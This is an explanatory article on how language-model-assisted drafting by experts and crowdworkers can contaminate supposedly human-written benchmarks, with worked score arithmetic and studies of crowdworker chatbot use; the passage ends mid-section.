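# Language-model-assisted writing in expert-written test sets

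## What an independent expert test set is for, and how model-written text enters it

An expert-written test set is a collection of questions, with answers or grading criteria, that professionals such as physicians, lawyers or translators write to measure how well a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) does their sort of work. Developers rely heavily on these sets after training one model on another model's text, because they assume the experts' text is free of any model's influence. That assumption is false when the experts draft their text with a language model. There is some evidence that this could happen. *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, had used a language model for 33–46% of the summaries in one paid task, though those workers were not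 experts and the summaries were not test items.

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 20,000 medical questions. The model wrote sixteen answers to each question, a judge model graded them, and training made the better-graded answers more likely. The judge used rubrics, which are written lists of grading criteria, produced by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The test was HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations. Physicians wrote the criteria for this test, and *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric-based grading, counts 262 physicians and 48,562 criteria. The best rubric-trained model beat a model trained on one overall grade per answer by up to 31% in relative terms.

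That gain may mean that GPT-4o's criteria capture much of what physicians look for, so the trained model picked up some of the experts' judgment. It could also mean that the model picked up GPT-4o's habits and produces the kind of answer GPT-4o's criteria favour, whether or not a physician would. HealthBench can help to separate these explanations only because physicians decided what counts as a good answer. If many of them had asked ChatGPT for a first draft of their criteria (a hypothetical, not an allegation), a model trained towards GPT-4o's preferences would score well under either explanation.

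Another comparison by Gunjal and colleagues depends even more on this independence. On 1,000 held-out conversations, a model trained on physicians' rubrics scored 34.8%, and one trained on model-written rubrics scored 35.9%. Training on model-written criteria apparently works as well as training on physicians' criteria, at least when the model writing the rubrics has a reference answer to work from. The similar scores would be much weaker evidence for this if a model had also helped write the test. In the main experiment, GPT-4o-mini still graded the responses in both training and testing, and independent criteria do not remove a grader's biases.

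The generator is the language model or translation system that produced a text or training set, here GPT-4o. A test set is independent if its writers produced the questions, answers and criteria without help from the models under test, related models, or the generator of their training data. Generated training sets can be very large. *The Aloe Family Recipe for Open and Specialized Healthcare LLMs* (2025) describes generating 182,736 step-by-step answers from the exam questions of a single medical data set, so any regularities in the generator's output are repeated many thousands of times in the training data.

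### Generator artifacts

A generator artifact is a regularity of wording, structure, content or error that comes from the generator rather than the task. The easiest artifacts to notice are stylistic. Many readers now take the em-dash as a sign that a model wrote the text, an association that *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) treats as anecdotal and in need of testing. The evidence for grammatical differences is stronger. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) compared models with people across several kinds of writing and found that models almost always use more present-participle clauses (the trailing "highlighting the need for..."), more nouns made from verbs, and longer words. Veselovsky and colleagues trained a small classifier on ChatGPT's summaries of some medical abstracts, and it was 97% accurate on summaries of abstracts it had never seen, so the features it detected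 did not depend on the topic.

Artifacts also appear in what a text includes and in what order. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, built a classifier that identified, with 97.1% accuracy, which of five models had written a text. The patterns persisted after another model rewrote, translated or summarised the text, which suggests that they are partly in the content. Different models also tend to produce the same ideas. When Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 responses compared it to a river.

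It is less clear how much more models converge than people would, since people may also give similar answers to the same prompt. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that different models produce strikingly similar answers even to open-ended requests. Schaeffer and colleagues objected that nobody had collected human answers to the same prompts, and that the similarity measure rates two answers to one prompt as alike even when their ideas differ.

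Peer review is the example closest to a grading rubric, and it does have a human comparison. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compares reviews of about 9,000 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Each paper had one review that a detector classed as human-written and one that it classed as model-written. The model-written reviews gave less weight to clarity and significance and more to reproducibility and scalability, and their scores averaged one point higher. Peer reviews are expert text, not test data, but reviewers and rubric writers both decide which qualities count.

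Language models also often make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions and looked only at cases where two models were both wrong. The two models gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed randomly among the three wrong options. This was more common between models from the same company and between more accurate models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasts, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions.

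Random guessing is a weak baseline because errors can coincide even when models are not alike. A tempting wrong option misleads people as well as models, a mistaken answer key makes two correct models look wrong on the same question, and an event that surprises everyone makes all the forecasts wrong in the same direction. Still, these results make it risky to assume that a test drafted with one company's model is independent of another company's model.

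### Question, reference answer, rubric

A test set has up to three written parts, and model-written text can enter through any of them. The small clinical test in *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models* (Ismail, Chen and Merali, 2026) has all three: a scenario, an ideal response and a rubric. A clinician writes the scenario, then drafts the ideal response, called the golden answer. This is a reference answer, meaning an answer or translation written by a person that graders use to score a model's output. The rubric is based on the golden answer. Each criterion has a weight from 1 to 5, and a model's score is the total weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight of all criteria.

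The damage from a model-drafted question is the least obvious. The question may take a form familiar to models or favour topics that models tend to raise, even though the answer is still the expert's own. A model-drafted reference answer matters more, because graders reward responses for being close to it, including its errors. Ismail and colleagues build the rubric from the golden answer, so anything a model left out of that answer would also be missing from the criteria.

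One of their scenarios concerns a woman with pre-eclampsia and severe asthma. A heavily weighted criterion requires the answer to recognise that asthma is only a relative reason to avoid the drug labetalol, so the doctor must weigh benefit against risk. All three models missed it. Of the 108 criteria with the top weight, 55 were not met by any model. The test kept only scenarios on which the models did badly, so that proportion is not typical of medicine. A clinician who had started from a draft by one of those models might well have written a rubric that lacked many of the 55, and the models would have scored higher as a result.

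Model text can also enter a test set openly and still influence what the expert writes. About 30% of the items in *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a test of legal and financial reasoning, are conversations of several turns, in which professionals write the user's side and open models supply the replies. The professionals write their own follow-up questions, but those questions respond to what was in a model's reply.

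### Degrees of assistance

Assisted authoring is writing in which a person uses a model to draft, rewrite, translate or polish the text they submit. It covers very different practices.

| Practice | What the person does | What plausibly carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Full generation | Gives the task to a model and submits the output | Style, content and errors |
| Post-editing | Corrects a machine's draft instead of writing from scratch | Content and order, much of the style, any error the person misses |
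| Rewriting or translation | Writes a text and has a model re-express it | Style, some shifts of meaning |
| Polishing | Asks for better wording | Style, occasional shifts of meaning |
| Grammar correction by a model | Asks for corrections only | Some style, occasional shifts of meaning |
| Advice | Asks a model for ideas or criticism, then writes alone | Some content, little style |
| Dictionary spell-checking | Fixes misspelt words | Practically nothing |

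In the best-known case in translation, reference translations for the 2020 round of WMT, an annual machine-translation competition, turned out to be post-edited machine drafts.

The right-hand column is partly inference, because the direct evidence comes from essays and web text, not test items. That evidence does show that editing changes text in different ways than generation does, not just to a lesser degree. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) had three models edit 1,000 human documents under 31 instructions and compared the results with fully generated text. Generated text had a more varied vocabulary than human text and a more even spread of word frequencies. Editing barely changed how varied the vocabulary was and made word frequencies slightly less even. Mainly, it greatly reduced the share of content words, as against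 function words such as "the" and "of".

Abdulhai and colleagues found changes that should raise that share. Three other models revised 86 student essays from 2021, adding adjectives and nouns and cutting pronouns and determiners. The two studies used different editors and instructions, which may explain the conflict, but it seems unwise to expect all edited text in a test set to show the same signature.

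Even light editing by a model can change a text's style and meaning. When asked for minimal edits only, the models in Abdulhai and colleagues' study still used 40–87% more adjectives and 31–56% fewer pronouns, while the students' own revisions typically shifted any part of speech by under 5%. One student had written that the perks of self-driving cars do not outweigh the cons. A model asked to fix the grammar reversed the claim, writing that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits. In a reference answer, that error would be attributed to the expert. *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* (Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth, 2026) similarly reports that people tend to make self-contained edits that keep the meaning, while models scatter changes that often alter it.

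A writer's request also doesn't determine how much a model changes the text. Prompts can specify polishing by degree or by an exact number of words, as in *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025). *MixDetect* (2026) found that measured editing rises with the degree requested, but with a rank correlation of only 0.578. A writer's statement that a text was only lightly polished is therefore weak evidence of how much the model changed it.

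Asking a model for advice seems to be the safest way to use one. In an experiment with 100 people recruited online, Abdulhai and colleagues found that participants who consulted a model but mostly wrote for themselves produced essays similar to those of people without access to one. The participants chose how much to use the model, so those who only took advice may have been more committed writers. However, their essays cited expert opinion, which the unassisted essays rarely did. That kind of influence matters for a rubric, because when a model suggests a criterion, it has determined what is graded, however the expert words it.

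### Who writes the tests, and under what pressures

Crowdworkers are members of the public who do small online tasks, usually for a fixed price each. Veselovsky and colleagues paid $1 for a summary they expected to take about four minutes, which works out to $15 an hour. A worker who pastes the instructions into a chatbot and finishes in one minute earns $60 an hour. A deadline is also a reason to use a chatbot.

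Professionals usually come through an agency or a data vendor, and their terms vary. *RAVEL* (2026) paid writing experts $10 per item of nine gradings, which shows that experts are also sometimes paid by the piece, although this work was scoring rather than authoring. For *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), a test in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting, a vendor's 38 annotators earned an hourly rate, often higher than that of full-time work in their fields. They spent 10 to 20 hours on each task and could contribute at most five tasks.

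Hourly pay removes the reward for speed, but the work is still tedious. Each ProfBench task needed around 15 to 60 criteria, every one with a written justification, and reviewers marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some stage. A chatbot's draft would be tempting even to an annotator in no hurry. Wang and colleagues forbade language models at every stage, and on that basis the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* lists the criteria as written without such help. The annotators agreed to the ban, but that does not establish that they all followed it.

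Writing in a second language is a more innocent reason to use a model. ProfBench drew annotators from eight countries and required English throughout. PRBench's professionals also wrote in English, on matters spanning 114 countries. An expert whose first language isn't English may have an independent view of the case and use a model only to express it, without thinking of this as cheating.

Academics write test items too, sometimes as volunteers in exchange for co-authorship. They aren't paid per item, but they are busy, and polishing their own papers with a model is accepted practice. *RubricBench* (2026), whose nine annotators included practitioners and doctoral candidates, states that its authors used AI tools to polish the paper's grammar and style. Someone used to polishing papers this way may not see why a rubric should be treated differently.

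### Authoring contamination, test leakage and open disclosure

Authoring contamination is undisclosed assisted authoring in a test set that its publishers present as human-written. It differs from test leakage, in which test items appear in a model's training data. Most researchers use "benchmark contamination" to mean leakage. A test set that a model helped to write can have authoring contamination even if none of its items appear in the tested model's training data.

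The usual defence against leakage is to keep test items secret. Wang and colleagues keep half of ProfBench private, and Akyürek and colleagues hold back a private set to watch for leakage in future models. Secrecy doesn't address authorship, because a private test may still have been drafted with a model such as GPT-4o. Ismail and colleagues call their contamination risk minimal because clinicians invented the scenarios and took none from published sources, which is a sound argument about leakage. They also base the validity of their rubrics on the golden answers having come from clinicians rather than models, but the quality checks they list cover structure, clinical soundness and grading, not how the clinicians produced the text.

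Some benchmarks use models openly. *OKBench* (2025) generates its questions automatically and has people check a sample. *RPC-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models understand research papers, reports who made its revisions: two models made 81% of the question revisions in its development and test sets, and people made 66% of the answer revisions. Disclosure does not remove artifacts, but it helps other researchers identify them. Wang and colleagues could criticise an earlier benchmark, DeepResearch Bench, because they knew that Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out far ahead of every other model, had written both the criteria and the reference answers.

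Whether assistance spoils a data set also depends on the data set's purpose. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026), a survey of researchers about crowdworkers, points out that model use undermines a study of human judgment but may matter less for looking up facts. A test of whether a model has learned experts' judgment is vulnerable in the same way as a study of human judgment.

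The contaminated share, written *e*, is the fraction of a test set written with a language model's help. Self-bias is the advantage a model gets on a test that it, or a closely related model, helped to write or grade. Researchers often estimate *e* by running a detector over the texts. To get *e* from the number of flagged texts, they need both the detector's false-positive rate, which is the fraction of human-written texts it flags as model-written, and its true-positive rate, which is the fraction of model-written texts it flags.

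## How shared model artifacts change test scores

A test set with some assisted items is a mixture of two tests. If every item counts equally and a fraction *e* of the items are assisted, a system's overall score is

score = (1 − *e*) × *H* + *e* × *M*

where *H* is its score on the human-written items and *M* is its score on the assisted ones. A developer who paid for an expert-written test wants to know *H*, but sees only the mixture.

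Suppose system A trails system B by *d* points on the human-written items and leads it by *L* points on the assisted ones. A comes out ahead on the whole test when its weighted lead is larger than its weighted deficit:

*e* × *L* > (1 − *e*) × *d*, which is the same as *e* > *d* / (*d* + *L*)

### A worked example

In this invented example, a developer trained system A on the generator's output, while system B has no connection with the generator. A scores 60% on human-written items and 78% on assisted ones. B scores 66% and 68%. B's lead on human-written items, *d*, is therefore 6 points, and A's lead on assisted items, *L*, is 10 points. A overtakes B when the assisted share of the test set, *e*, exceeds 6/16, or 0.375.

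| Contaminated share *e* | Score of A | Score of B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 66.0% | B by 6.0 |
| 0.1 | 61.8% | 66.2% | B by 4.4 |
| 0.33 | 65.9% | 66.7% | B by 0.7 |
| 0.46 | 68.3% | 66.9% | A by 1.4 |

The last two shares are the ends of the range that Veselovsky and colleagues estimated for crowdworkers writing summaries. They aren't evidence about experts, but they show that a share estimated in another setting could be enough to change the winner.

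A system's uplift is its score on assisted items minus its score on human-written ones. A's uplift is 18 points and B's is 2. Contamination moves the comparison in A's favour by *e* times the difference between the uplifts, here 16*e* points. At *e* = 0.1, B still ranks first but has lost more than a quarter of its lead. Much less contamination can reverse a smaller lead. If B led by only one point on human-written items and the uplifts stayed the same, a contaminated share just above 6% would put A ahead. If B led by more than 16 points, no amount of contamination would put A ahead.

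Scores on assisted items may be higher for reasons other than artifacts. Writers may turn to a chatbot for the duller, easier items, which every system would do better on. B's score gives a rough idea of how much easier the assisted items are for a system with no link to the generator.

The same arithmetic applies when a developer compares a model with its own earlier version. Suppose that training on generated data raises the score on assisted items by 10 points but doesn't change the score on human-written ones. If assisted items make up 40% of the test set (*e* = 0.4), the developer sees a gain of 4 points and concludes that the training worked.

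Image recognition provides a precedent involving ordinary labelling mistakes rather than model-written text. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates that an average of at least 3.3% of labels are wrong across ten test sets. Larger networks tended to reproduce the systematic mistakes more closely. On ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, the small network ResNet-18 outperforms the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels if the prevalence of originally mislabelled images rises by 6%. Machine-drafted text also reversed a ranking at the 2020 round of WMT.

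### Why a bigger test does not help

Error bars on a test score cover noise, the slight variation in score from one sample of items to another. Contamination is a bias that pushes the score in the same direction whichever items the writers produce, so it doesn't average out.

In the example with *e* = 0.46, A's expected score is 68.3%, although it scores 60% on human-written items. With 100 items marked right or wrong, the usual 95% interval runs from about 59% to 77% and just includes 60%. With 10,000 items, it runs from about 67.4% to 69.2% and excludes 60%, the figure the developer wanted. A's false lead over B is too small to distinguish from noise with 100 items, but is just statistically significant with 10,000.

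Statisticians know this problem from surveys. Meng (2018), in *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)*, calls it the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* describes two surveys in India in 2021 that overestimated how many adults had received a first COVID-19 vaccine dose. The average error was 37% in the survey with a median of 25,000 respondents and 14% in the one with 2,700. Those errors came from who answered the surveys, not from how the questions were written, but adding questions to a test set likewise doesn't remove an error that the questions share.

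Adding more writers may not help either if they all consult the same chatbot. Researchers often have several people do the same work separately and treat their agreement as a sign of reliability, because people working alone are unlikely to make the same arbitrary choices. But a shared chatbot can lead them to make the same arbitrary choices, so their agreement is no longer good evidence of reliability.

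In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested how a model's suggestions affect human labels. They had 410 crowdworkers label quotations from community conversations by theme. In the main experiment, the conversations were about health and vaccination in New York, and five workers judged each quotation. Without suggestions, all five chose only 8% of the labels that GPT-4 had assigned. When GPT-4's labels were already highlighted, all five chose 38% of them. A researcher who saw only the second set of labels could easily have concluded that the task was clear and the workers were careful. However, the task had several defensible answers, and suggestions probably have less influence where only one answer is right.

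### Shared method variance

Psychologists worked on this problem long before language models existed. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) describes every test as a combination of a trait, which the tester wants to measure, and a method, such as a questionnaire or ratings by classmates. People's scores differ partly because of the method, so two tests that use the same method tend to agree even if they are meant to measure different things. The variation in scores that two tests share because of their common method is called shared method variance.

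One of their examples is a 1934 study of schoolchildren. Classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but much of that probably came from the way children rate each other, for instance by giving high marks for everything to classmates they like, rather than from a link between the two traits. The courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy.

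A test score can be modelled simply as *t* + *m* + *r*, where *t* is the trait, *m* is the effect of the method, *r* is random error, and the three are uncorrelated. Two tests of the same trait have a covariance of Var(*t*) + Var(*m*) if they use the same method, but only Var(*t*) if their methods are unrelated. With invented variances of 4 for the trait, 4 for the method and 2 for error, the correlation is 0.8 with a shared method and 0.4 with unrelated methods. The shared method makes the tests look twice as consistent, although they measure the trait no better.

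In a test of a language model, the trait might be medical judgment, and the method includes how the questions and grading criteria were written. Training data from GPT-4o and a test drafted with GPT-4o share part of their method. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) applies Campbell and Fiske's framework to language models and argues that leaderboards often capture method variance, including sensitivity to artifacts in reference texts.

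Campbell and Fiske define reliability as agreement between maximally similar methods, and validity as agreement between maximally different ones. By that standard, a second benchmark adds little support if both benchmarks' writers used the same chatbot. Campbell and Fiske also treat independence as a matter of degree, so a second benchmark drafted with a different company's model would add some support, though less than one that experts wrote unaided.

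### Questions, reference answers and rubrics

The size of the uplift depends on which part of the test the model helped to write. In *SILENCER*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) attributed the advantage that models have on benchmarks they generate themselves to three sources, namely wrong answers in the key, the choice of question topics, and the style of the wording. To isolate style, they had a model paraphrase human-written questions and kept the human answers. On mathematics and language-understanding tests, wrong answers contributed 67–80% of the advantage, topics 11–18% and style 9–15%. No expert had checked these benchmarks. An expert would probably remove some of the wrong answers, which would reduce the advantage and increase the shares due to topics and style.

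With questions, the main problem is selection. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had models write passages for a translation test. They found that a model avoids passages it can't translate well if it has to supply the translation too. Gemini 2.5 Pro's error score on passages it wrote in Bemba, a Zambian language, was 2.73 when it wrote them together with English translations and 8.49 when it wrote only the passages. Claude's score hardly changed (3.89 against 4.07), so the effect varies a lot in strength between models.

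A model may also handle text in its own style better than other models do. Xu and colleagues saw this most clearly in languages with little training text, where the models relied on a few repetitive patterns. They report that such patterns are minimal in widely used languages, so an English question that an expert only polished with a chatbot is probably a minor concern.

When a model drafts the **reference answers**, errors it shares with the tested systems distort the scores. Suppose the key has ten wrong answers in a hundred. A system that makes the same ten mistakes gains ten points, while a system that gets all ten right loses ten. Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they used one model's answers as the key for marking others. The key inflated the scores of models less accurate than the one that wrote it, especially those from the same company, and lowered the scores of more accurate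 models, whose right answers were marked wrong wherever the key was wrong.

Several other models checking the answer key may still miss these mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. Attractive wrong options explain many of these shared errors.

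When the reference answer is free text, a system can also score higher by making the same points in the same order as the generator, even if another expert would have chosen or ordered them differently.

The most serious problem with model-written **rubrics** is what the model leaves out. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026), a study of legal work, points out that an evaluator cannot apply a criterion that is absent from the rubric. In *RubricBench*, judge models pick the better answer in each of 1,147 pairs. They were about 27 percentage points more accurate with human-written rubrics than with rubrics they wrote themselves. Rubrics from five automatic methods contained only 26–54% of the human criteria.

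One task is to write Java code that converts every possible SQL query into another query language. The human rubric requires the answer to state that covering all cases is unrealistic. The model's rubric requires full coverage and particular software libraries, so an honest answer that explains the limits fails and one that falsely claims to be complete passes. The 27-point gap is probably larger than it would be for ordinary tasks, because the benchmark deliberately includes many pairs in which the worse answer looks more impressive.

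In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing what happens when a system learns to satisfy a model's criteria. They had three models each write a rubric for each of 105 HealthBench conversations. They then had GPT-5.6-Terra edit its own answers to satisfy every model-written criterion, and rescored the edited answers on the physicians' rubrics. Satisfying Opus-5's rubrics, which worked best, gained only 11% of the physicians' criteria that the original answers had missed. Satisfying the other two models' rubrics gave no significant gain.

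By contrast, answers edited to fail the model-written criteria also failed 55–70% of the physicians' criteria they had previously met. Model-written rubrics seem fairly good for detecting bad answers but poor for improving decent ones. The model's authorship may not explain the whole gap, since two physicians working separately might also choose different criteria.

These findings are in some tension with the HealthBench gains that Gunjal and colleagues got from training on GPT-4o's rubrics. However, their model was much weaker and probably had more obvious faults to correct. GPT-4o also had reference answers to work from. Both results could be right, in which case a model's criteria would help early in training and help less as the trained model improves.

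A system can meet a generator's criteria without meeting an expert's, which matters for contamination. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* adds that rubrics are consistent within a single model but differ considerably between models. A system trained on one generator's rubrics could therefore have an advantage specific to tests drafted with that generator. All of this evidence concerns rubrics that models wrote alone, whereas an expert who edits a draft would restore some of the missing criteria.

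### When contamination does little harm

The distortion in a comparison between two systems is *e* times the difference between their uplifts, so the comparison is not distorted when the uplifts are equal.

It doesn't matter much who drafted a reference solution if anyone can check the answers without relying on its author, for example by running code against a set of tests or verifying a proof with a proof checker. The choice of questions may still favour the model that helped write them, and someone still has to make sure that the tests check the right things.

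The check also has to be done by a program rather than a language model. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had language models judge answers against criteria that a program could verify, such as a ban on commas. Some models were still over 50% more likely to pass a failing answer when they had written it.

Contamination also does little harm when the artifacts don't affect the score. A chatbot may have polished the wording of a multiple-choice question, but the score depends only on which letter a system chooses. The same polishing could matter in a reference translation that a program compares word by word with a system's output.

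Equal distance from the generator is a weaker protection, because it can preserve the ranking of two systems without keeping their scores accurate. Two systems from unrelated companies, neither trained on the generator's output, may both gain a few points from assisted items. Their ranking then stays the same, but both scores are too high. Equal distance is also hard to establish, because relatedness comes in degrees. *Preference Leakage* (2025) studies judge models that favour systems trained on related models' output. Its measure of favouritism averaged 19.3% when the training data came from a model descended from the judge, and 8.9% when the data came from another model in the judge's series.

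A developer who trains a model on generated data can't assume that the versions before and after training are equally distant from the generator, because the training brings the model closer to it.

A large enough real difference between models will show in the scores despite shared artifacts. Xu and colleagues conclude that frontier models can still reliably benchmark open-source models when the gap in quality is large. For smaller gaps, a developer would need estimates of *e* and both uplifts to correct the result statistically.

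### Whether an expert's approval is enough

A publisher might reply that none of this matters if a qualified expert read and approved every item. A correct drug dose is correct whoever drafted it, and editors and senior doctors routinely approve other people's drafts.

Expert review supports the correctness of test items, meaning that what they say is true or defensible, but their independence depends on who chose the content. Suppose there are thirty defensible criteria for a good answer about chest pain, and a physician has room for ten. If a chatbot drafts ten and the physician reads them carefully and approves them all, every criterion is correct, but the selection came from the chatbot. A system trained on that chatbot's preferences will tend to meet those ten more often than the ten the physician would have picked.

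Approving criteria is also easier than writing them. A reviewer only has to judge whether each criterion is acceptable, and nothing on the page draws attention to a missing one.

Schroeder and colleagues' experiment shows that human review can leave much of a model's influence on labels in place. They scored GPT-4's labels with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and mistaken labels. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels from unaided workers and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions as text. The workers could reject any suggestion, and they weren't obviously careless, since they took no less time than the unaided group and failed about as many comprehension checks. The suggestions also changed the content of the labels. Unaided workers applied the theme "Basing decisions on data" to 4 of 200 quotations, while workers with suggestions applied it to 19.

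The assisted labels may have been better. GPT-4 may have pointed out themes that unaided workers missed, in which case 0.79 would be closer to the truth than 0.47. There was no expert answer to compare with, so the experiment can't be used to tell. That uncertainty is itself a problem, because labels made with GPT-4's help can't be used to test whether GPT-4 interprets the quotations as people do.

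Experts may resist suggestions better than crowdworkers do, but Schroeder and colleagues do not settle this. Expert approval is probably enough for a question with one right answer that the expert can verify directly. It is much weaker for a rubric, where many different selections would be acceptable. To test this, some experts could write items unaided while others approve a model's drafts for the same cases, and the same systems could then be scored on both sets. If a system trained on the generator's output gained no more from the approved drafts than unrelated systems did, the publisher's defence would hold for that kind of item.

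## Measurements of language model use by crowdworkers

The most direct measurements of people submitting model-written text as their own paid work come from studies of crowdworkers, because researchers can hire a hundred of them in a day and record what they type. The figures range from under 1% to more than 80%, and much of that spread comes from differences in what the researchers counted.

### The Mechanical Turk study of June 2023

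Veselovsky and colleagues based their estimate of 33–46% on 46 summaries. They reused a 2019 task in which workers had shortened the abstracts of 16 papers from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Around 1 June 2023, they asked workers on Mechanical Turk to condense one of these abstracts to about 100 words. They received 48 summaries from 44 workers and removed two duplicates.

Ready-made detectors did poorly on these texts. The commercial detector GPTZero recognised only six of ten summaries that the researchers had generated with ChatGPT, so they trained their own classifier for this task. They used 320 ChatGPT summaries as model examples and, as human examples, the 16 abstracts and 128 summaries from the 2019 study, which predate ChatGPT. They prompted ChatGPT with the workers' own instructions because they had found in their logs that workers often copied those instructions, presumably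 to paste them into a chatbot. The classifier correctly labelled 99% of the summaries it hadn't seen in training.

The classifier gives each text a probability of being model-written, and the researchers chose a threshold for counting it as such. With a threshold of 50%, they counted 21 of the 46 summaries as model-written (46%, 95% confidence interval 31–61%). With a threshold of 98%, which leaves out doubtful cases, they counted 15 (33%, interval 20–45%).

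They then compared the result with a log of each worker's typing and pasting. Workers had pasted something into 41 of the summaries and typed the other five from start to finish. All 15 summaries above the stricter threshold involved pasting, but this is limited support for the classifier because most of the summaries did. Picking 15 summaries at random would have avoided all five typed ones about 12% of the time.

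The pasted text is better evidence of language model use. Many workers reused sentences from the abstract, which doesn't require a chatbot. In 13 summaries, however, the longest passage shared with the abstract was less than a tenth of the abstract's length, so most of the text had come from somewhere else. The classifier flagged ten of those 13 summaries and only five of the rest. A worker could also have drafted a summary in a word processor and pasted it, but it is unlikely that ten workers did so and also happened to write like ChatGPT.

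The sample is large enough to show that model use was common among these workers, since even the lower end of the stricter interval is one in five, but too small to show whether the share was a quarter or a half. The intervals also account only for chance in which workers took the job, not for classifier errors.

Veselovsky and colleagues chose summarising because it is laborious for people and easy for a chatbot, and they say the figure may not hold for tasks that are hard for models. Writing a question that current models can't answer correctly is one such task. Drafting ten grading criteria from a page of instructions is closer to summarising, because a writer can paste the instructions into a chatbot and get usable text back.

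### The follow-up on Prolific

About a month later, the group repeated the task on Prolific, a platform that caters to academic researchers. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), published in *Communications of the ACM*, reports on summaries by 161 workers who were not told whether they could use a model. The group used a new classifier trained on far more data. According to the paper's 2023 preprint, the training data consisted of 724 human summaries and 1,440 by two OpenAI models.

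The researchers estimated the share of model-written summaries in three ways. Counting every summary to which the classifier gave a probability above 50% of being model-written produced an estimate of 33.3%, with an interval of 25.9–40.1%. Averaging the probabilities, after adjusting them to be more realistic, gave 35.2% (29.8–40.6%). Correcting the simple count for the classifier's error rates gave 35.4% (27.8–43.0%).

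These estimates all depend on the same classifier, so their agreement is weak evidence that it was right. The preprint reports a more independent check, in which GPTZero flagged 28.5% of the summaries. The typing log was also more informative than on Mechanical Turk, because only 53% of the Prolific workers pasted anything. The classifier flagged 55% of the summaries with pasted text and 9% of those without.

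In a second experiment in the same paper, 720 workers did the task under various measures to prevent model use. The researchers compared summaries of the same abstract by the longest sequence of words they shared in the same order. The summaries that the classifier flagged scored 45.6% on this measure of similarity, and the others scored 27.1%. Part of that gap is expected, because a classifier that selects texts resembling ChatGPT's will select texts that resemble each other.

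The flagged summaries also kept more of the important content. They retained 40.1% of the words that the researchers had marked in the abstracts as naming the participants, treatment or outcomes, compared with 31.2% for the other summaries. The researchers found a similar difference when they grouped the summaries by whether the workers admitted using a language model, so the classifier's choices don't explain the result.

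A buyer who checks reference answers for completeness will tend to keep answers written with a language model and send back unaided ones, so ordinary quality control could raise the share of assisted answers in a test set. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, a 2026 review, makes a similar point about online studies, where researchers have long taken careful, coherent answers as a sign of good data.

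Both studies are baselines from the summer of 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old. Even within that summer, the estimate from averaging the probabilities fell from 35.2% in the first experiment to 27.6% among unrestricted workers in the second, 20 days later. The intervals overlap, so the difference may be due to chance.

### From a flag rate to a contaminated share

With *e* as the contaminated share, the texts that a detector flags are the model-written ones it catches plus the human-written ones it flags by mistake:

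flag rate = true-positive rate × *e* + false-positive rate × (1 − *e*)

Solving for *e* gives

*e* = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

Suppose a detector flags 33% of a test set and has a false-positive rate of 1%. If it detects 97% of model-written text, *e* is 0.32/0.96, or 33.3%, so the correction hardly changes the estimate. If it detects only 60%, *e* is 0.32/0.59, or 54.2%. In that case, about 542 of 1,000 texts would be model-written. The detector would flag about 325 of them and wrongly flag about five of the 458 human-written texts, for a total of 330.

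A catch rate of 60% is realistic. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) reports that a commercial detector with almost no false positives missed between 6.5% and 79.8% of model-rewritten abstracts, depending on the model version.

The false-positive rate can matter just as much. Zhang, Katoh and Pei (2025), in *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys*, used four OpenAI models to detect AI-generated answers to open-ended survey questions. Four of the surveys were from 2021, before ChatGPT, so the researchers counted every flagged answer in them as a false positive. The other three were from 2023 and 2024. The last column of the table below applies the formula to their averages, assuming the detector catches all model-written text. If it catches less, the contaminated share is higher.

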